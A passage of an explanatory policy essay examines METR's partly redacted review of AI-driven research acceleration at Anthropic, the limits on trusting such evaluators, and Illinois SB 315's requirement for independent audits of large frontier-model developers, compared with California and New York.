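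To go further, the reader has to trust METR. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR would report a doubling with probability 0.8 if one had happened and 0.2 if it hadn't. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, even if the withheld evidence would justify a ratio of 50 for anyone who could read it correctly. Without that evidence, METR's reliability limits how much the report can raise the reader's confidence.

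That limit matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check the judgement they most need to check. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is especially hard to assess because Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

METR took several steps that gave readers more reason to trust its review. It took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It disclosed that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between capabilities and safety. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

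METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The auditors in Gujarat risked losing fees if they displeased a factory, and an unpaid evaluator can feel similar pressure if a company can deny it future access.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His agreement does little to corroborate those conclusions, because he and METR were looking at the same company's data. It is also unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic, since a finding of rapid acceleration could lead to stricter safety measures but would also publicize the company's progress.

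Ajeya Cotra (2026) had warned of this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that publishing evidence lets companies copy one another's safety practices, brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and lets outsiders see which evaluators do good work. But the same details can also help competitors develop AI faster. A description of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help outsiders judge the risk, and might also help another developer catch up.

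Developers and reviewers can disclose more than the verdict without publishing everything. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that developers say when further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. METR's table does part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. A second team with the same access would be more useful to a sceptical reader if it reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's. That team could expose a mistake in METR's reasoning, but not one in the records Anthropic gave both teams.

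### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Google, says that outside assessment complements developers' internal work. This is sensible, since a developer knows its own model better than any outsider can. But the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and if outside assessment is voluntary, the developer decides whether it happens, what it covers and what the public can read.

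The case for making outside review compulsory rests on the weaknesses of voluntary review. Anthropic chose to open its records and also chose to drop part of the planned work. Another developer could refuse review altogether, and developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge makes refusal more embarrassing, but a legal duty to allow review would give evaluators less reason to worry about being invited back.

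Cotra has a different objection to the current enthusiasm for audits. She thinks developers' safety claims are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence than check compliance with weak standards. The DeepMind review supports her point about vagueness, because the reviewers had to define severe harm before they could assess a claim about it. However, the prospect of an audit could push developers to write verifiable claims.

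### What Illinois will require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest developers. According to Latham & Watkins, the law, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to have a yearly audit by an independent third party if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Companies that qualify after that have 90 days before the requirement applies, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

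California and New York also require large developers to publish frameworks, documents that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audits:

| | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2028 | No | No |
| Private lawsuits | Barred | Barred | Not expressly barred; covered employees can sue over retaliation |

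A published framework lets outsiders criticise a developer's plans and gives the state something to enforce. But a company could publish a framework and then ignore it, so the document alone is weak evidence of what the company does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying on developers' own reports. An auditor who can inspect records and question staff might catch a company that ignores its framework.

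According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law requires a framework to cover internal governance, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. The audits could therefore supply some of the evidence about the organisation that the DeepMind reviewers wanted. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting and publishing the results, so the developer does not fully control either.

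The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, which is a narrower question than whether the models are safe. A developer writes its own framework, so it could pass by faithfully following a weak one. METR assessed whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right, which is harder and which an Illinois auditor may never have to do. The developer also hires the auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system.

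The penalties are small for companies of this size. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity or losing a cautious customer may deter them more.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the law requires a profession that doesn't exist. METR needed about six person-months to study one question at one company, and few people have its staff's experience. Developers and would-be auditors have until 2028 to prepare. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that developers must also work out how to fit the audits into what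 they already do for California and New York.

Hospitals and carmakers will get only limited help from these audits. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, not errors such as missing a small bleed or a cyclist at dusk. A hospital whose stroke tool runs on a general-purpose model could use a published audit to judge whether the developer follows its own procedures, but it would still have to test the tool on its own scans.
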